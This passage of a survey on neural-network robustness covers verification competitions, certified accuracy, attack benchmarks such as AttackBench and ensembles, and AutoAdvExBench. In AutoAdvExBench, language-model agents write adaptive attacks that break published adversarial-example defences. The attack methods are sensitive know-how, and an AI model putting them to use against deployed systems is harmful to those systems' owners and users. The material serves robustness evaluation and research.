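The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the first tool loses points. If nobody finds one, the reported proof counts as correct. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and searches for their extremes. Its developer calls its "proved" answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet it earned full marks on two benchmarks in 2026.

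A result on small vision transformers is also doubtful. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, often in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed images on which a long PGD attack succeeded, so other tools had little chance of finding a counterexample to a false proof. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, but it gave ten wrong answers or invalid counterexamples on other benchmarks.

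Two benchmarks address this weakness. One turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, was proposed by the α,β-CROWN team and includes counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the 2026 main ranking was on SoundnessBench. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

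Rounding can also affect whether a counterexample works. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report counterexamples that worked only on some hardware. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample with fixed software versions. If its outputs missed the conditions by no more than 0.0001, it still earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

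### Winners and solved shares

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third among seven tools. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, when the main ranking covered 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Instances solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
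| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also an organiser, created the new tool Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then calculates bounds without splitting cases. It still solved nearly half the instances, so many are no longer hard.

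The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 93.8% of the instances, but this figure somewhat overstates its ability. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and both leading tools solved every instance in it. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 90.9%. It solved 63.3% on a set of image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, another organiser, selected partly for difficulty. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which may have helped it, since some tools could not handle every type of network.

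### How large the instances are

The number of benchmarks grew from 25 in 2025 to 30 in 2026, counting those outside the main ranking. The largest network is still VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters that was already in the 2022 contest. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, 15 in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. Some of the 18 allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image.

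The number of inputs has grown more. The largest 2026 benchmark has 1.2 million inputs, compared with about 150,000 for VGG-16. But the tools found counterexamples for all six instances in the 2026 benchmark, so no tool had to prove that a property held at that scale.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved each instance in under eight seconds. Splitting the input range works well with two inputs but badly with thousands. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, in which every pixel may change, use networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is about a hundred times as large.

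### The traffic sign benchmark

Postovan and Erașcu turned GTSRB into a verification benchmark, which the contest first used in 2023. Its three networks are binarised, meaning most or all of their weights, and many of the values passed between layers, are either −1 or 1. Such networks suit cheap hardware in cars. The largest of the three takes up 226 kilobytes, compared with 6.9 megabytes in an ordinary number format.

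| Input size | Parameters | Clean accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 1.78 million | 96.45% |
| 48 by 48 pixels | 0.91 million | 95.28% |
| 30 by 30 pixels | 1.01 million | 81.54% |

For each network, the benchmark uses three randomly chosen test images and tests each at L-infinity epsilons of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 out of 255. This gives 15 instances per network and 45 in total. At 480 seconds per instance, the time limits add up to exactly six hours.

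No tool proved a single instance in 2023 or 2026. The table shows how many each refuted with a counterexample.

| Year | Tool | Refuted | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Marabou | 18 | 1 | 30 |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | −60 |
| 2023 | PyRAT | 7 | 1 | −80 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | −290 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 36 | 0 | 360 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 22 | 0 | 220 |
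| 2026 | PyRAT | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Marabou won this benchmark in 2023 because of the penalty, even though it found fewer than half as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN. In 2026, nine instances remained undecided by any tool.

The 2026 log lists the instances in groups of five, apparently in order of epsilon. Eight of the nine undecided instances come first in their group, so they probably have an epsilon of 1. If so, the tools refuted 35 of the 36 instances with an epsilon of 3 or more, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than six seconds. The networks are not robust to perturbations of those sizes on the chosen images.

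At an epsilon of 1, the networks may be robust even if no tool can prove it. Binarised units make bounds very loose because their output jumps from −1 to 1 when their input rises above zero, whereas a ReLU's output increases gradually. If a binarised unit's input can cross zero at all, its output range is as wide as possible, and the bounds on the next layer have to cover that whole range. Nine combinations of image and network are also far too few to estimate robust accuracy.

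### What a proof covers

A proof in this contest covers one network, one image and one limit, epsilon, on how much each pixel may change. If a tool proved that a network's answer on a photograph of a sign could not change at an epsilon of 1, the answer could still change at an epsilon of 2 or on the next video frame. Retraining the network would invalidate the proof. The proof also doesn't cover a sticker on the sign, because a sticker changes some pixels by much more than epsilon. Postovan and Erașcu also define robustness for all images at once, but consider it too computationally demanding to check.

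The proof does not show whether the original answer was right. Many verifiers' calculations also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so a result proved by a very narrow margin may not hold in practice.

The same method can cover other kinds of change that can be written as ranges. One benchmark tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly in an indoor scene. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a much-reduced version of the YOLO object detector and tests whether at least one box is still labelled with the right object. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances.

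### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

Kaulen trained networks to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The highest possible robust accuracy counts both the certified images and those on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. The last row shows the most robust network on RobustBench.

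| Network | Epsilon | Clean | Certified | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| RobustBench record | 8/255 | 93.63% | None | 75.28% |

At 8/255, the best certified figure is less than half the best empirical one, mainly because CNN-7 is much less robust than the record holder appears to be. The verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided for CNN-7, so weak proofs can explain only a small part of the gap.

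The training method explains much of the difference. It adds a loss based on interval bounds to the usual adversarial loss, so the network learns to keep those bounds tight as well as to classify images. This makes proofs easier but limits what the network can learn, as its clean accuracy of 57% shows. The record holder's 75.28% is unproven, but an attack would have to halve it to reach CNN-7's level, a far larger drop than years of public attacks achieved against the CIFAR-10 challenge network.

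Unfinished proofs matter more at 2/255. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify, but with a small chance of error. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if this label has a probability $p$ above one half under normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with an L2 distance below

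$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64.

The program must estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network. Each certified answer requires running the network thousands of times. The method needs no knowledge of the network's internals, so the network's size affects only the running time.

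Its guarantees are much weaker for L-infinity limits. On CIFAR-10, an epsilon of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74. To cover that distance with the same noise, the network would have to give the same label to more than 99.97% of the noisy copies.

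## Benchmarks that score attacks and automated attackers

Verifiers can prove robustness without relying on any attack, but they cannot yet handle networks as large as the leading ones on RobustBench. The robustness of those networks is measured by attacking them, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Some researchers have therefore begun to rank attack programs, or AI agents that write their own attacks, instead of defences.

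### AttackBench

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it beats older ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object in *AttackBench* that these comparisons differ from paper to paper in their networks, measures of success and amount of computation. Many researchers also take their attacks from software libraries, whose developers often rewrote the code without checking that it performed as well as the original.

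AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image. A pass is one run of the network, either forwards to get its output or backwards to get the gradient, so an ordinary gradient step uses two. The benchmark stops the attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found by then. Many libraries instead return the last image, which may be worse than an earlier one. Attacks that need a fixed epsilon, such as PGD, have to use some of their passes to search for the smallest epsilon at which they succeed.

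Cinà's group tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' own code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 on four ImageNet networks, almost always with default settings. The tests covered the L-infinity, L2, L1 (the sum of all changes) and L0 (the number of changes) norms.

### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. Together these make up the results of an imaginary best attack, $a^*$. Write $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ for the network's robust accuracy against attack $a$ at a given epsilon, $\rho(0)$ for its clean accuracy, and $\epsilon_0$ for the epsilon at which $a^*$ brings robust accuracy down to zero. The optimality of attack $a$ on this network is

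$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A_{a^*}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad A_a = \int_0^{\epsilon_0} \rho_a(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

$A_a$ is the area under the robust accuracy curve, which is small if the attack succeeds with small perturbations. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial examples up to $\epsilon_0$ scores 0%. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over all networks.

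The invented attacks P and Q from the first section show how this works. The network classifies all three clean images correctly, so $\rho(0) = 1$, and the best attack succeeds on the last image at $\epsilon_0 = 1.5$.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 86% |
| Attack Q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Best of both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 100% |

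The area is the average distance over the three images, with any distance above 1.5 counted as 1.5. For attack P, the score is $(1.5 - 0.87)/(1.5 - 0.77) \approx 0.86$. A test at a single epsilon could have favoured either attack, because P fools more images at 0.3, the two tie at 0.7, and Q fools more at 0.85.

A weakness of the score is that the hardest image sets the range. Suppose the test set had a fourth image on which both attacks needed a perturbation of 5. Attack P would then score 98% and attack Q 92%, although neither had improved. In a test set of thousands of images, a few very robust ones can push every score towards 100%, so a gap of one or two points near the top may matter more than it seems.

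The best attack is also only the best of those tested. AttackBench covers gradient-based attacks, which may all miss the same adversarial examples if a defence masks its gradients, yet one of them could still score close to 100%.

### Winners and faulty copies

On CIFAR-10, the top-scoring attacks were σ-zero under L0 (98.4%), PDPGD under L1 (93.2%), Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) under L2 (92.9%), and the targeted version of Auto-PGD (APGD) under L-infinity (97.6%). One-step FGSM scored 62.9% under L-infinity. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't affect the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

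Members of the AttackBench team invented two of these winners, σ-zero and DDN, which is a reason to want outside confirmation. However, the team has published its code, and anyone can add a competing attack.

The choice of implementation often mattered more than the choice of attack. For example, APGD is one of the best attacks in the benchmark, but some implementations of it are among the worst.

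| Attack | Dataset | Better version | Worse version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1 | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | One random start or five |
| APGD, L2 | ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | Loss function |
| APGD, L-infinity | ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | Loss function |

The ART version makes five random starts at each epsilon and runs out of passes before it reaches the smaller epsilons. This is not exactly a mistake, because with an unlimited budget five starts should do at least as well as one. AttackBench therefore measures an attack together with its default settings, which is useful because many people will run the attack with those defaults. In the two ImageNet cases, the original code did worse because it used the cross-entropy loss by default. AutoAttack protects its users from this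 problem by running APGD with two different losses.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Users are more likely to notice a crash than a weak implementation that runs normally and makes the defence look stronger. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds that weak implementations could undermine official certification, since the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A company could pass a robustness test only because its library implemented a good attack poorly.

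### Combining minimum-norm attacks

No attack reached 100%, so a combination should do better than any single one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to divide a fixed number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks. These attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, whereas AutoAttack tests one epsilon at a time. The pool had seven attacks, including DDN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Most could run from several random starts, and all could target particular wrong classes.

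The procedure builds the ensemble step by step:

1. Start with no passes for any attack.
2. For each attack, calculate how much a larger share would raise the ensemble's average optimality per additional pass.
3. Give the passes to the attack with the largest gain.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or nothing helps any more.

The ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image for each distance. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later. More passes can only reduce the distances found, so if a new defence already looks weaker after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, its developer can reject it without running the rest.

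DDN received no passes in any of the L2 ensembles, although AttackBench had ranked it first for that distance. An ensemble gains most from attacks that succeed where the others fail, so an attack that performs well overall may add little.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on those 13, at the epsilons AutoAttack normally uses.

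| Distance | AutoAttack's passes per image | Networks on which the ensemble was at least as strong | Average robust accuracy under the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 219 to 3,682 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 372 to 7,006 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 192 to 6,691 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack skips images it has already fooled, so it needs fewer passes on weak networks. It used fewer than 12,000 passes on every network here. Under L-infinity, the distance used in RobustBench's main rankings, the ensemble used more passes and was slightly less effective. But it produces the whole curve of robust accuracy against epsilon, while AutoAttack would need a separate run for each point.

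The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack under L2 was measured on 13 test networks, none of which were trained for L2. Twelve were trained to resist L-infinity perturbations and the other was trained for L0. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under L2 was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the ensemble. But four of the CIFAR-10 networks used to build the ensembles were trained for L2, and on those the two methods never differed by more than 0.1 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to overestimate robustness mainly for networks tested under a distance they were not trained for, and RobustBench's L2 ranking is probably sound for networks trained for L2.

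Scionis and colleagues make a stronger case against ranking networks at one epsilon. When they recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten epsilons under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Their alternative, the Defence Optimality Index, compares the area under a network's curve with the best that any tested network achieved on each image. By this measure, a network from Gowal's group came first under L-infinity, although two others had higher robust accuracy at 8/255 (67.9% and 67.8%, compared with 66.7%). The same network ranked in the bottom half under each of the other distances.

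The index avoids picking a single epsilon by giving equal weight to every epsilon up to the point where every network fails on every image. Some of those perturbations may be large enough to change what the picture shows. A user who cares about small perturbations would do better to look at the small-epsilon part of the curve.

Scionis and colleagues also acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it cannot reliably test defences that mask their gradients. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack to test such defences. For an unfamiliar defence, the new ensembles are better used alongside AutoAttack than as a replacement.

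### AutoAdvExBench

Neither AutoAttack nor these ensembles can read a defence's code and change their approach. Adaptive attacks have always needed an expert to do that. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could do it instead. The agent is a language model with tools to read and write files and run programs.

Carlini's group began with 612,495 papers and used automatic filters to reduce them to 1,652 that might describe defences. The group then checked these by hand and kept 211 clearly different defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it relied on outdated libraries. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers, including TRADES, adversarial logit pairing and k-winners-take-all. The group added 24 exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness, which are published defences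 rewritten to be easy to analyse, for a total of 75 defences.

For each defence, the agent gets the paper, the code, a working version of the model, 1,000 images and an L-infinity limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It must return copies of the images altered within that limit. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark also records the average robust accuracy over all defences, which is 85.8% if the agent returns the images unchanged.

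When asked directly to write the attack, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke no defence, even with eight attempts each. When they could run the program and correct its errors for up to 30 rounds, the best of them broke three. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that worked in four stages, with a check after each. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds results for a newer model.

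| Agent | Date of results | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| All agents combined | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Exercise scores are a poor guide to performance on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but better on the real code.

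These scores are well over a year old, and language models have since become much better at long programming tasks. The scores are therefore better evidence of what agents could already do in mid-2025 than of what they can do now.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%, even though that defence makes gradients unreliable. Researchers had already published attacks on this and several other defences in the set, so a model might have learned about them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

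### Messy code or strong defences

An agent's failure could mean that the defence is strong, but in many cases the code was the obstacle. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through the four stages as follows:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 |
| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out an iterative attack that breaks the defence | 11 |

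Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent attacked anything. Some defences change the image in ways that were hard to rewrite in the required form. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but rejected it because the outputs did not match exactly.

Old software caused similar trouble. Sixteen of the defences use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. No model broke any of these 16 defences in the March 2025 tests. Without them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31% instead of about 21%. The agent's logs are public on the page *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, so other researchers can check where each attempt went wrong.

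An agent's failure to break a defense does not show that the defense is robust. Expert attacks had already removed most of the apparent robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere", yet in the March 2025 results the most successful agent only lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

Other failures reflect strong defences. TRADES had a clean accuracy of 85.4% in this test, so an agent had to push its robust accuracy below 42.7% to succeed. The best result was 57.2%, close to the 56.6% that the TRADES paper reports under PGD. The agent had evaluated a robust network reasonably well, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. Several other defences in the set also use adversarial training, so even a perfect attacker would probably not score 100%.

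The gap between exercises and real defences therefore has more than one cause. The exercises have cleaner code, but they were also designed for students to break. Scoring agents only on defences that experts have already broken would separate the two explanations better. If an agent could break nearly all of those, its failures on new defences would also be more informative.

### If expert evaluation becomes cheap

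In the March 2025 tests, an attempt to attack one defence cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1. The whole benchmark took 24 to 56 hours to run on a machine with one GPU. Expert labour had been the main obstacle to adaptive evaluation.

If agents become good at this work, researchers could test a defence before writing a paper about it, and reviewers could test it before accepting the paper. Anyone could verify a successful attack without trusting the agent's account, by checking that the altered images were within the limit and running them through the model. A failed attack would still prove nothing, as with human attackers, but researchers might be tempted to present it as evidence of robustness.

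A high AutoAttack score would then be weaker evidence of robustness by itself. Many leaderboard entries have never been tested with an adaptive attack, which is understandable when one takes an expert several weeks, but there is little excuse for omitting it if it costs a few dollars. MeanSparse, the gradient-masking method behind RobustBench's current CIFAR-10 record, would be an obvious one to test first.

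Defenders could also tune their defenses against cheap agents, as they already do against AutoAttack. But an agent can try a different approach each time, and a leaderboard could retest all its entries whenever a stronger agent came out. RobustBench would then depend less on volunteers to find the attacks that AutoAttack misses.
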